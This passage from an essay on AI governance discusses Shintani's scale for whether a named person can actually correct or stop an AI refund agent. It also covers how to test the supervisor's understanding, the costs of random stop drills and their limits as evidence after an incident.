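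Shintani builds this idea into a scale for human authority over AI-assisted work. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to the refund agent.

| Score | What Shintani requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No accountable person can accept, correct or withdraw the result | Nobody at the company can cancel a refund |
| 1 | There is a named approver, but her practical authority or criteria are unclear | The policy names Ada, but she has no access to the stop button |
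| 2 | Meaningful review takes place, but some responsibilities are unclear | Ada reads the refunds, but nobody knows who may reverse one |
| 3 | Documents set out the roles, the criteria and workable ways to correct or withdraw the result | A written procedure tells Ada when and how to stop the agent |
| 4 | Someone has used the arrangement in an actual revision, a rejection or a clearly labelled test | Ada rejected a refund on 3 March, and it stayed unpaid |

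Shintani accepts work that scores 3, so good paperwork can be enough. For an agent that spends money, 4 seems a better minimum, because people often don't discover that a procedure fails until they try it. Requiring companies to label tests also makes sense, since it keeps them from later presenting a drill as a real intervention. The scale is provisional, though, and Shintani designed it for finished work that people keep and reuse, so a live AI service would need broader criteria. The top score also has no expiry date, so a single rejection two years ago could still earn it.

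A supervisor who doesn't understand what she is approving can make little use of her power, so an interviewer should also ask Ada what she approved and why. On Shintani's separate scale for evidence of ability, a rehearsed account scores 1 out of 3, a successful explanation of the central reasoning scores 2, and applying that reasoning to a suitable new task scores 3. For example, asking a program's maintainer to change its units can show whether she understands the conversion. An interviewer could ask Ada how her limit of 20 orders a minute would affect a school whose pupils all order through one account. Even if nobody had mentioned schools before, she should be able to work out that the pupils would share one limit.

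The interviewer also has to decide how much understanding is enough. Loi admits endorsing an AI-drafted interpretation of Sartre without the specialist knowledge needed to judge scholarly challenges to it. Similarly, Ada doesn't need to be able to write the code, but she should know what it will do to customers. The interviewer should ask her soon after the approval, because after a year an honest supervisor may have forgotten the case, and a careless one may have had time to study the file.

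### Cost, preparation and the day in dispute

Generating forty pictures costs little, but running an hour-long agent task forty times costs more, and each run needs a restored copy of the files and services that the agent used. Stop tests interrupt real work. Companies will therefore have to reserve most of these tests for a sample of tasks and for decisions that could do serious harm.

People also prepare for tests. If drills always take place on the first Monday of the month, Ada will be at her desk with the instructions open. Random timing helps, though colleagues may warn each other. An artist can practise with an image generator before demonstrating her control in court, and become much better at steering it than she was when she made the disputed picture.

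The most serious limit is that a demonstration establishes only what a person can do at the time of the assessment, as Shintani notes. If Uber tested its risk team today, the results would not show how employees handled drivers' accounts in 2018. Regular tests at random times are more informative, but many are needed. If Ada's stop failed on one day in ten, 20 tests on randomly chosen days would still have a 12 per cent chance of finding no failure.

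An investigator should also compare the test conditions with those on the day of the accident, including the agent's version, Ada's permissions and her workload. A successful stop a week earlier, under the same conditions, is decent evidence that she could have stopped the agent. The evidence is much weaker if she was supervising one agent during the test and six during the accident.
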